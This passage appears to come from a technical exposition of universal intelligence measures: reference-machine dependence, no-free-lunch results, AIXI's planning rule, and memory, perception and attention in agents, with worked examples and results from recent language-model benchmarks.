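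A more basic obstacle is that convergence concerns the beliefs of an agent that keeps learning, whereas Υ is a fixed sum. The examiner's weights in that sum don't change, however much the agent learns within each environment.

Neth raises a further difficulty with using such weights in practice, since different computable approximations to them do not always converge. This puts the usual answer to the weights' dependence on the machine, which is more data, in tension with the usual answer to their uncomputability, which is approximation.

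A stricter form of the invariance reply would accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the normal practice in the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, where theorems don't depend on the machine. But no ranking of agents that behave differently meets this standard. If two agents choose different actions after the same history, one computable environment reproduces that history and then gives the first agent full reward and the second none, and another environment does the reverse. Leike and Hutter use environments like these to prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Hibbard's construction can put half the weight on either environment, so either agent can rank higher, depending on the machine.

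### The search for a natural machine

The measure therefore needs a defensible reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example the number of its internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they added that it could matter significantly for agents less complex than the machine. Their expectation is unproven but reasonable, since an agent that copes with most moderately complex environments has a score that depends less on how they are weighted.

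Another idea is to accept a machine only if short translators exist in both directions between it and some trusted machine. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the trusted machine. Their estimates suggest that the rule might also accept their threatening machine. With ε at one thousandth, that machine can run the trusted machine's programs with about ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the trusted machine, the favoured policy and ε, but a policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to describe.

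In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find the natural machines by comparing how easily they imitate one another. For example, an odd machine might print a fixed string of a million random bits when given the program "0", but otherwise behave like an ordinary machine whose programs all begin with an extra "1". The odd machine can imitate the ordinary one by adding one bit to each program. The ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the odd one, because it has to be given the string. Müller hoped that unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate. One could then start from any machine, feed it random bits, see which machine it ends up imitating, and continue from there. Each machine's natural weight would be the share of time spent at it in the long run.

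Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist. In some endless chains of machines, each machine imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the process can drift along the chain and never return. Müller compares them to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself. Müller also argues that every other attempt must leave some arbitrariness, because one can always rename the objects that the strings describe, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of names.

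Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the arbitrary choice either, because the weights for the average are also arbitrary. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted average of the probabilities from all universal machines equals the probabilities from some single universal machine.

If we can't choose the machine on mathematical grounds, perhaps we can choose it on physical ones. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes a physical measure of complexity, on the ground that some true theory describes the processes of our universe. Hibbard would write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, which makes them more like the physical world. He would also set a minimum program length so that no single short program can dominate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it isn't clear how to choose the minimum, and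 that one can't assess subjects of low ability without simple environments. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag and Hutter started from one machine and looked for better ones, on which highly useful programs are short.

These proposals give up some generality because they favour agents suited to a world like ours. This helps people who are building agents. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) calls the dependence on the machine very useful, because the choice of machine can give an agent prior knowledge and reduce the data it needs. But when the aim is to test agents, this dependence biases the results towards those that already have the knowledge.

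Researchers could also settle the choice of machine by agreement. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it. Everyone could still write programs in their preferred language by using an interpreter. Such a convention would make scores comparable, as the metre does for lengths. But switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

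### No free lunch

A more radical objection is that no agent can be better than another across all environments. It comes from the *no-free-lunch theorems*. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight.

Suppose, for example, that an agent sees two bits and has to guess a third. If all eight strings of three bits have equal weight, each pair of bits is followed by a 0 as often as by a 1, so every strategy is right half the time. Now give 000 and 111 a weight of ¼ each and the other six strings 1/12 each. The first two bits now help predict the third, and an agent that repeats the last bit it saw is right two thirds of the time, while one that always guesses the opposite is right only one third of the time.

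Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act. If all environments that have a given number of internal states and never return to the same state get equal weight, every agent has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. For any environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that differs only in giving 0. The agent meets that state at most once, so it cannot use its history to tell which of the two environments it is in. Hibbard notes that the physical universe never returns to the same state either, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere, so the condition is less artificial than it looks.

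Bruce Edmonds used the 1997 no-free-lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem assumes equal weights, while their measure uses unequal ones. This is correct, but unequal weights are not quite enough to avoid the problem. Hibbard had wondered whether some reference machine would give all agents nearly the same score even under Legg and Hutter's formula. Leike and Hutter later built one for agents that live for a fixed number of steps. In the simplest case, the agent has two possible actions, and each program on this machine begins with one extra bit per step, which sets whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to its average score, even though the measure still weights environments by program length.

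The answer to the no-free-lunch argument therefore has to be that environments that are simple *on a reasonable machine* count for more. This depends on an assumption about which regularities matter, which Occam's razor alone doesn't provide.

An agent with a high score may still do worse than a specialist at the specialist's own work. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one that AIXI controlled, because AIXI would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system starts with a good deal of knowledge, but it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

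### Trying the measure on particular agents

On an ordinary reference machine, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. It plays chess extremely well but can't do anything else, and chess has little weight because its description is long. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward following each action after each observation. The learner chooses the action with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They argue that it outscores Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. The definition implies this ranking, though some people will think it wrong because Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the learner is a few lines of code. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but programmers would have to modify Deep Blue.

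An agent that acts at random also scores low, though not zero. It has a value of ⅓ in the ball-and-buttons game and does as well as any other agent in environments where the reward doesn't depend on actions. Legg and Hutter place it near the bottom of the scale, above only agents that actively try to do badly. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns the best agent into the worst. A very low score can therefore come from an agent that understands its environments perfectly but aims for the opposite of what they reward.

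Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring were the criterion for intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Their measure avoids this because a bacterium would also have to do well in many environments unlike its own to score highly. A bacterium can swim towards food by sensing whether the concentration is rising, so it would probably do better than chance in some simple environments. Testing this would require deciding which chemical stands for which observation and which movement for which action. Neth notes a similar problem for prediction, where one can encode the same real situation as a string of bits in many ways. Legg and Hutter's formula takes the encoding as given, but a bacterium's score could depend heavily on it.

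The same goes for people, to a lesser degree. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. They wonder whether some learning programs might score higher.

In the game with twenty 10-dollar notes, the sensible player says "yes" every time and gets shot at the thirteenth note. If each note is worth a twentieth of the total reward, and we ignore any rounds spent experimenting, this player collects twelve notes in the rigged game, for a value of 0.60. A player who says "no" only to the thirteenth collects nineteen, for 0.95. In the plain game, which has no gun, the values are 1 and 0.95. The sensible player therefore loses 0.35 in the rigged game and gains 0.05 in the plain one, and comes out ahead over the two games if the plain game has more than seven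 times the weight. The rigged game has less weight because its program is longer, since it has to specify the exception as well as the ordinary rule. Three extra bits are enough, because they make the ratio eight to one. On a natural machine the exception would surely take more than three bits, but on a machine with a built-in command for an exception in round thirteen, the player who happened to say "no" would be the more intelligent of the two.

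## Planning and memory

Legg and Hutter work through a series of simple agents, each slightly more capable than the last, to show that the universal intelligence measure ranks agents sensibly. One of the first is the learner that outscored Deep Blue with a simple table of average rewards. It does badly in two environments that a child could master within minutes. One requires it to remember what it has just done, and the other requires it to give up a small reward to get a larger one.

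### Remembering the last action

The first environment has two actions, up and down, and shows the agent nothing but its reward. In cycle *k* it pays 2⁻ᵏ if the agent's latest action differs from the one before, and otherwise nothing. The first comparison comes at cycle 3, when there are two actions to compare. An agent that alternates perfectly therefore earns 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 and so on, which adds up to 1/4. Other agents earn less, in proportion to how often they change their action:

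| Behaviour | Chance of a change | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always alternates | 100% | 1/4 |
| Acts at random | 50% | 1/8 |
| Keeps to one action, but acts at random 10% of the time | 9.5% | 0.024 |
| Never changes | 0% | 0 |

The third row shows what the learner gets if it settles on a favourite action, which is much worse than acting at random. The learner's table compares up with down, but neither action is better than the other. The reward depends on the relation between two successive actions, which the table cannot represent.

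Legg and Hutter's next agent keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards. It has separate entries for "up after up" and "down after up", so it can learn that changing its action brings rewards. Learning this adds little to its score, because the rewards halve with every cycle. An agent that acts at random for the first three comparisons and alternates perfectly afterward scores 0.14, against 0.125 for one that never learns.

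They conclude that the agent with the longer memory has the higher universal intelligence, since it can adapt to every regularity that the other can. But it may adapt more slowly where the previous action is irrelevant, because its larger table divides the same experience among more entries and takes more cycles to fill. The table also grows quickly as memory lengthens. With two possible actions, a record of the last 20 actions has over a million possible contents, most of which the agent will never encounter.

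### Giving up a reward now

The second environment is a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4) in cycle *k*, or climb, which earns nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle *k* earns 2⁻ᵏ. Resting in cycles 2 and 3 earns 1/64 + 1/128 = 3/128. Climbing in cycle 2 and sliding in cycle 3 earns 0 + 1/8, or 16/128. Climbing and then sliding earns 16/3 times as much as resting twice, and the ratio is the same for any two successive cycles.

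An agent that always chooses the action with the larger next reward will rest forever on the slide, even if it predicts every reward correctly, because resting always gives some reward and climbing gives none. Legg and Hutter's remedy is a minimal form of planning in which the agent maximises the sum of the next two rewards, assuming it will choose the second action well.

Neither environment gives the agent any observations besides its reward, so both technically meet the definition of passive. The agent still needs memory and planning, because its actions affect the rewards for later actions. Planning is therefore useful wherever actions have lasting consequences, whether or not those consequences appear in the agent's observations.

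Looking two cycles ahead isn't enough for a slide that takes two cycles to climb. With two possible actions per cycle, looking 20 cycles ahead means comparing over a million sequences. Many learning programs avoid this search by recording the total reward that tends to follow an action over a longer period. Their choices still depend on later consequences, but they have to encounter those consequences before they can take them into account.

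### Exploration

An agent that has always rested at the bottom of the slide has no data on what happens when it climbs. This problem never arises in series prediction, but an agent that acts must sometimes choose an action for what it will learn from it.

The simple learners explore crudely, by acting at random 10% of the time. On the slide, half of those random actions are climbs, so a learner that has settled on resting takes 20 cycles on average to try climbing. By then only about a millionth of the available reward is left.

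A better explorer looks for information where it expects to find it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) tests this with a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with an arm on each side. One arm contains a reward, and only a cue in a separate place below the junction shows which one. An agent that goes straight to an arm finds the reward half the time. Visiting the cue first guarantees the reward but delays it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worthwhile if it takes at most 13 rounds, since 0.95¹³ is just over one half.

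### AIXI's decision rule

At each step, Hutter's AIXI works out how likely each computable environment is, based on the history so far and a prior that favors simpler environments. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It has no separate rule for exploring.

In symbols, let *h* be the history, and let μ(h) be the probability that environment μ gives to the observations and rewards in it, given the agent's actions. The predicting part has two steps. The first is to weigh the environments:

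w(μ | h) = 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(h), divided by the sum of the same product over all environments.

The second is to average their predictions of the next observation *o* and reward *r* after an action *a*:

P(o, r | h, a) = the sum, over all μ, of w(μ | h) × μ(o, r | h, a).

This is Solomonoff's predictor again, except that the programs now respond to actions. The planning part uses these probabilities to value each action:

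Q(h, a) = the sum, over all *o* and *r*, of P(o, r | h, a) × [r + V(h′)].

Here h′ is the history extended by *a*, *o* and *r*, and V(h′) is the largest Q of any action after h′. The calculation sets V to 0 after the last round that counts and works backwards. AIXI takes the action with the largest Q.

Suppose AIXI has narrowed the possibilities in the T-maze to two equally likely environments, one with the reward on the left and one with it on the right. Turning left at once is worth ½. After a visit to the cue, one environment has all the weight, so the correct turn is worth 1 whichever way the cue points. The visit is therefore worth 1, minus the value lost to the delay. AIXI explores because it calculates V(h′) with the weights it will have after seeing the cue. An agent that planned with its present weights would assign no value to seeing the cue.

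Even if K were computable, this rule would be hard to run, because two actions and two possible responses per round give about a trillion futures over 20 rounds. The rule is still informative as an ideal. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe AIXI as converging to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. That condition excludes many environments, such as Leike and Hutter's, in which a wrong first step leads to hell.

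### Does planning reduce to prediction?

AIXI is also the best argument for the view that planning is just prediction plus a mechanical procedure. All its information about the world is in the predicting part. The planning part consists of sums and maxima, which are the same in every environment, and no other way of planning can improve on it. With unlimited computation, two agents of this kind could differ only in how well they predict. Some researchers go further and treat planning itself as inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* does this and adds "epistemic priors", starting assumptions that favour informative actions. An agent could also skip planning by predicting what an expert would do and then doing it.

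The argument against the reduction is that computation uses resources. Checking a plan takes one prediction per step, but finding one may require predicting the results of a great many plans. The Rubik's cube illustrates this for people, and a recent experiment found something similar in language models.

Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, described a simple grid world to seven models in words. The description contained the position of every object and the effect of every action, so the models had nothing to perceive or discover, and nothing to recall beyond the text in front of them. In one task the models received a list of actions and had to say where the agent would end up. In another they received a target and had to supply the actions. Two of the strongest models scored as follows on single attempts:

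| Task | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result of 26 or more actions | 93% | 77% |
| Find a plan where the reference solution takes 21 to 30 actions | 60% | 48% |
| Find a plan where it takes more than 30 | 36% | 22% |

The two tasks used different levels of the game, so the comparison isn't exact, but Malek and colleagues consider the gap too large for this difference to explain. A conventional program can solve every one of these grids quickly by searching outwards from the start. The written answers of the two Claude models suggest that they fell short because of how they searched. They proposed a route with a single turn, shifted it by a row or column if an obstacle was in the way, and settled for the first route that looked clear. If a simple route like this is open, it is close to the shortest, but the method fails when none is, for example because the agent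 must first move away from the target.

Kimi K2.5's overall success rate at planning rose from 75% with one attempt to 95% with three, which suggests that its failures came from too little search rather than missing knowledge. The models ran with their default reasoning settings, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the percentages matter less than the gap between the tasks.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar division statistically. They gave language models 1,040 planning questions of eight types and tested whether a single ability could explain which questions the models got right. Two abilities fit the results much better, provided that a model's chance of answering correctly is its chance of success on one ability multiplied by its chance on the other. A model with chances of 90% and 20% would then answer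 correctly only 18% of the time, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

The first ability is answering questions about single steps, such as which actions are possible now and what state each leads to. The second is answering questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether any sequence of actions leads to a given state. Larger models, and models that reasoned in writing, did better on the first kind of question but hardly any better on the second. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so the second ability may still improve with size.

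"Can this state be reached?" is a question about what would happen, as a defender of the reduction can reply, but the answer depends on the best of all possible sequences of actions. An agent that can predict the result of any one sequence still has to find the best one. Planning reduces to prediction for an agent with unlimited computing power, which can check every sequence. Any other agent also needs skill at search, so two agents with the same knowledge of an environment can earn very different rewards in it.

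### What memory has to hold

AIXI uses its whole history at every step, but a real agent needs a shorter substitute. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes memory as a function that condenses the history. After each step, the agent computes its new memory from the old memory, its latest action and the latest observation, and can then forget the details.

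The standard candidate for such a summary is the *belief state*, which gives the probability of each possible state of the environment in light of the history. If b(s) is the present probability of state *s*, then after an action *a* and an observation *o* the new probability of a state *s′* is proportional to

P(o | s′) × the sum, over all *s*, of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

The sum predicts the effect of the action, and the first factor corrects the prediction using what the agent then observes. RockSample, one of the tasks that Tao and colleagues use, involves this kind of reasoning. An agent has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones, and can test a rock from a distance with an unreliable sensor. Suppose half the rocks are good and the sensor is right 80% of the time. One "good" reading raises the probability that the rock is good to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A "good" and a "bad"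 reading cancel out. Seven "good" and three "bad" readings, in any order, give 99.6%, the same as four "good" readings alone. The agent only has to store one number for each rock, however many readings it has taken.

If two histories lead to the same belief state, each possible future is as likely after one as after the other, so no agent can gain by telling them apart. This assumes that the agent knows the rules of the environment. If it doesn't, it is also uncertain about the rules, and its belief state must include something like AIXI's weights.

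A good choice often requires much less than the full belief state. In the simplest T-maze, the agent sees a cue at the start that tells it which way to turn, and then walks down a corridor to the junction. The junction looks the same in either case, so an agent without memory is right 50% of the time. An agent that remembers the cue is right 100% of the time, and the cue is a single bit. Whatever else it saw on the way is irrelevant. A table of the last two steps, like that of Legg and Hutter's agent, is no use in a corridor longer than that, whereas one bit carried forward from step to step works for a corridor of any length. (An agent that can leave a mark in the corridor doesn't even need the bit.)

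Learning to store a single bit can be difficult, even though storing it is trivial. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes programs trained to imitate an expert in such a maze while keeping as little information as possible. In one version, all eight training runs succeeded with corridors of 5 and 10 cells, seven with 20 cells, three with 40 and five with 80. The successful runs carried between 1 and 1.25 bits down the corridor, close to the theoretical minimum of 1. Learning to keep the bit is hard because it does not affect any action until the junction, so for most of the walk nothing indicates that it is worth keeping.

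Memory also determines whether exploration is worthwhile. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates agents with memories of different quality in a T-maze where a cue in a side room shows which arm is correct. With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it learns to look for longer. With a 70% chance, it learns to go back and check again when it seems to have forgotten. With no memory, it guesses without visiting the room, which is the right decision because it would forget the cue before reaching the junction.

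Even perfect memory cannot give an agent information it never observed. Tao and colleagues distinguish three agents in a version of Battleship. The first sees only whether its last shot hit, the second sees a chart of all its earlier shots, and the third also sees where the ships are. By remembering its shots, the first agent can match the second, but no memory could give it the ship locations that the third agent sees.

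### Working memory and long-term memory

An agent in the T-maze has to remember the cue and the rule that the cue indicates the arm with the reward. It needs the cue only until the next turn and should then replace it with a new one, but it needs the rule on every run. *Working memory* holds the cue and other information needed for the current task. *Long-term memory* holds the rule and other information that stays useful from one task to the next. An agent that remembers the cue but hasn't learned the rule still has to guess. In people, working memory is also closely related to reasoning.

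Legg and Hutter's framework does not distinguish working memory from long-term memory, because an agent there has a single unbroken history. The distinction comes from the way real agents work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes three tiers of memory in language-model agents: the text the model is currently processing, external storage, and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The current text is roughly a working memory, which preserves details but only temporarily. The weights are roughly a long-term memory, which lasts but loses detail.

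*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) measures how much short-term and long-term memory each help agents operate a phone, for example to copy information from one app to another. Without short-term memory, the agents hardly functioned. Removing long-term memory from one agent, Agent-S2, reduced the share of tasks it completed within three attempts from 45% to 25%.

### Telling memory failures from planning failures

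A wrong turn in a T-maze could mean that the agent forgot the cue, or that it remembered the cue and chose badly. Malek and colleagues isolated planning by giving a model all the information it needed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) took planning out of the test by supplying the plan.

In one experiment, language models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

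Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model is right with probability *p* at each step and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for 99% accuracy and 693 for 99.9%. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, they edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they corrected every answer, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted errors, the models made more errors of their own.

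The failure lies in updating memory, the step that combines the old summary with the new observation. It is not ordinary forgetting, because the earlier totals were still in the text. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer were unaffected by earlier errors and could add up far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six. Written steps plausibly help by serving as extra working memory that keeps each partial sum available for the next.

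When an agent has to both plan and keep track of its environment, researchers can check which fails first. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built an agent that writes down its estimate of the state of the world, uses it to choose an action, and then updates the record. They tested it in three simulated worlds, including one that involves moving objects between rooms and containers. Because the simulator tracks the true state, they could compare that state with the agent's record at every step and check whether the action was possible.

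They then looked at failed runs in which the record had become mostly wrong and the agent had attempted an impossible action. The record went wrong first in 71% to 78% of these runs, depending on the world and the model. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step, and in at most 3% the impossible action came first. The record typically went wrong two steps before the impossible action. The success rate also fell abruptly as the worlds grew. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the world of rooms and containers, the agent always succeeded at the smallest size tested, 5, and never at 20 or above.

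Most of these agents, then, were choosing actions for a world that no longer matched the real one. But the design undercounts planning failures because only impossible actions count as failures, so legal but pointless moves are left out. Song and Cai also traced the order of failures in only two small models, the other being GPT-4o mini.

Memory can also fail in a less obvious way, by changing an agent's behaviour without giving it useful information. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, first show what useful memory looks like. A robot sees which of two drawers an object is in, goes through several unrelated episodes, and then has to open the correct drawer when both are closed. Without memory it succeeded in 39.1% of 202 trials, and with memory in 74.3%. It did no better when told the correct drawer, so the remaining failures were failures of movement. The 39.1% is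 about what guessing would give, since a random guess picks the correct drawer half the time and half of 74.3% is 37%.

They then examined robots whose memory was a set of numbers that the system had learned to store. In a task that required remembering a colour, changing those numbers by the smallest possible amount altered the outcome of 11.9% of trials. Swapping in a memory of a different colour had no clearly greater effect than swapping in another memory of the same colour. These robots performed close to chance even when their memory was left unchanged, so they may have had little useful memory to disrupt. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) reports a similar result in another system. In one task, giving the robot a different memory changed its movements in all 24 comparisons but never changed which option it chose.

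## Perception and attention

At the junction of a T-maze, an agent sees the same thing whether the reward is on the left or the right. Remembering the cue solves the problem, but the agent must first recognise the cue as a cue. A real agent doesn't receive a neat symbol that means "left". It receives pixels, sounds or text, and *perception* is the step that turns these raw observations into a description of the situation that can guide action. (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use the word differently, for the pair of reward and observation that the agent receives.)

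Legg and Hutter's framework leaves the agent to work out which observations represent the same situation. An observation can be any symbol, including a whole camera image, and nothing in the framework indicates that two images differing in a single pixel show the same room. An agent that treats situations needing different actions as the same cannot act well in all of them, while one that separates situations needing the same action learns slowly.

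### When different situations look the same

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called it *perceptual aliasing* when an agent's internal description confuses different states of the world. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) illustrates this with an agent that leaves an office to find a printer. It often ends up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions. An agent that always does the same thing in a "hall" will get stuck in one of them, so its average time to reach the printer is infinite. Choosing at random is better because the agent eventually gets out of either hall.

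Aliasing also distorts what an agent learns. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes a world where two states both look blue, but the same action brings very different rewards in each. Suppose going left earns 1 in one blue state and 0 in the other, while going right earns 0.6 in both. An agent that visits them equally often records an average of 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, so it learns to go right. An agent that could tell the states apart would average 0.8. Evolutionary methods, which score whole policies instead of single actions, can partly avoid this problem by favouring policies that stay out of the bad blue state, although the agent still can't tell the two apart.

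*Uncertainty Maximization in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) describes a method by the computer scientist Andrew McCallum that separates identical-looking states when they lead to different rewards, so that the agent remembers a distinction only when it is useful. In the blue states, going left sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0. This could be because "blue" covers more than one situation, or because a single state gives a random reward. The agent has found a real distinction only if something else, such as the route it took, predicts the reward.

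*Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) treats aliasing as the special case in which several hidden states always produce the same observation. An agent that looks again at an aliased hall sees the same thing, so it has to remember how it got there, move on, or look at something else. In RockSample, by contrast, the sensor is noisy, so a second reading gives the agent new information.

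A test could avoid the problem by using only environments that show their full state, as many board games do. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject this restriction because many real problems hide part of the situation, especially social ones, where each individual has a different, partial view.

### One task for many senses

Anyone who tests very different agents has to decide how to present the task to each of them. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on any ordinary test because she could not have communicated her answers to the testers.

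Their answer is to separate the task from its *interface*, the form in which an agent receives observations and gives responses. A universal test then consists of one task and infinitely many possible interfaces. In the ball-and-buttons game, the task is to choose the option that matches the one shown. A chimpanzee could see a ball in one of three cells, a blind person could hear one of three tones, and a program could receive one of three numbers. Comparative psychologists already do something like this by hand when they adapt an experiment to a new species.

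A fair interface, on this view, must neither add information about the task nor hide any. One way to make this precise is to require a one-to-one mapping between the observations in two interfaces, so that each can be recovered from the other. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that this isn't sufficient, because the recovery may take a lot of computation. For example, scrambling the pixels of every picture according to a fixed secret pattern would lose no information, but hardly anyone could recognise a face. In one of their tests, the same exercise can appear as a raw string of characters or as a coloured display, and they expect people to score much better with the display.

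They therefore propose to use the interface that suits the agent best. Let π be the agent, M the set of tasks, and θ a configuration, meaning a choice of timing and resolution. If Υ(π, M, θ, τ) is the agent's score on an ordinary test lasting for time τ, its universal score is

U(π, M, Θ) = the maximum, over all configurations θ in Θ, of the limit of Υ(π, M, θ, τ) as τ grows.

Timing includes both how long the information stays in view and how long the agent has to respond. The chimpanzee Ayumu can note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one in that time. The tester would try a task in one configuration, record the result, and use it to choose the next task and configuration. After a poor result, the tester could make the task easier or change the interface.

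This procedure can show that an agent has an ability, but not that it lacks one. There are infinitely many configurations, and a better one may always remain untried, so the score is generally an underestimate. A long search can also train the agent, in which case the test partly measures what the agent could become. Testers can avoid this by resetting a program between trials, but they can't reset a chimpanzee. The procedure also assumes that testers know what the agent finds rewarding and which channel it uses. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a fully universal test that takes a reasonable time is "just a theoretical idea", though tests for more limited settings may be feasible.

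Taking the maximum creates two further problems, one of which is luck. An agent that guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. If a tester tries 100 configurations with 20 new questions each, there is an 88% chance that at least one will score that high. The tester can correct for this by retesting the agent in its best configuration on fresh questions.

The other problem is that the best interface may do part of the task for the agent. Suppose an agent has to discover which of ten lights matters. An interface that makes that light much brighter still shows the same ten lights, and one can translate it exactly into the plain version, but it gives away most of the answer. Designers can forbid such an obvious hint, but it is harder to say where helping an agent's senses ends and solving the task for it begins, because recognising what matters is part of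 perception.

### Ten cues, one of which matters

*Attention* means selecting part of the available information to process when an agent can't process all of it. A small example shows how this helps with learning. In each round, ten lights are on or off at random, and the agent presses one of two buttons. The correct button depends only on the seventh light, but the agent doesn't know this. After each press, it finds out whether it was right.

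Ten two-valued cues have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An agent that treats each combination as a new situation must learn 1,024 separate answers. It guesses the first time it meets each one, so it makes 512 mistakes on average before it has learned them all. An agent that looks only at the seventh light faces just 2 situations and makes one mistake on average. Their chances of being right in the next round are as follows:

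| Rounds already played | Agent that treats every combination as new | Agent that uses only the seventh light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

The second column shows the disadvantage of treating situations as different when they need the same action. Whitehead and Ballard made the same criticism of programs that describe every object in a scene, arguing that most of the detail is irrelevant to the task and interferes with learning.

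The comparison is slightly unfair, because the successful agent already knows which light to use. But an agent can find that out quickly if it assumes that only one light matters. There are then 20 possible rules, since each light could indicate either button. The first round eliminates one of the two rules for each light. Each later round has an even chance of eliminating any particular wrong light, so after eight rounds there is a 93% chance that only the seventh light remains. An agent that always follows the majority of the surviving rules makes at most four mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

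This agent processes all ten lights in every round to find the right one by induction. AIXI would do much the same without assuming that only one light matters. It gives shorter programs more weight, and the program "follow the seventh light" is short, while a list of 1,024 arbitrary answers takes about 1,024 bits, so AIXI arrives at the simple rule.

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't count how much computation an agent uses, so attention raises an agent's score only through this faster learning. If the game lasts 1,000 rounds and each correct answer earns a thousandth of the total reward, the agent that treats every combination as new has a value of about 0.68, while the agent that eliminates rules gets at least 0.996. Once the second agent has found the right rule, it could stop looking at the other nine lights, but its score would be the same if it kept examining all ten.

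### Learning where to look

Selection directly helps an agent that can't process everything. Suppose it can read only three of the ten lights in each round. If it always reads the same three, chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that they include the seventh light. In that case it can learn to be right every time, and otherwise it has to guess and is right half the time, so its expected long-run accuracy is 65%. An agent that learns to read the seventh light approaches 100%.

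An agent that selects the wrong information faces perceptual aliasing again, because situations that differ only in the seventh light look the same to it. Whitehead and Ballard describe this as a dilemma, since an agent has to attend to the objects that matter for a task in order to learn it, but has to know something about how to solve the task in order to learn which objects matter.

They built a program that learns what to look at and how to act at the same time, in a world of blocks. At any moment it registers the features of only a few blocks. Besides actions that change the world, it has *perceptual actions* that change which blocks it is looking at. It learns from easy problems first, gives up on those it can't yet solve, and uses what it has learned to solve slightly harder ones.

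The program must also avoid misleading descriptions. According to *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011), it detects aliasing, where one description covers several different situations, from the direction of the corrections to its estimates. If an estimate turns out too high in a world without randomness, the description behind it is probably aliased. This reasoning fails when rewards are random, and Whitehead and Ballard restrict their method to deterministic worlds. For images, *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* instead presents a program that starts with few visual features, accepts the resulting aliasing, and adds informative features to remove it.

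### The operation called attention in transformers

Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, contain an operation that is also called attention. It works on *tokens*, the words or pieces of words into which the model divides its text. For each token *i*, the network calculates a list of numbers called a query, and for each token *j* it calculates a key and a value. The weight of token *j* for token *i* is

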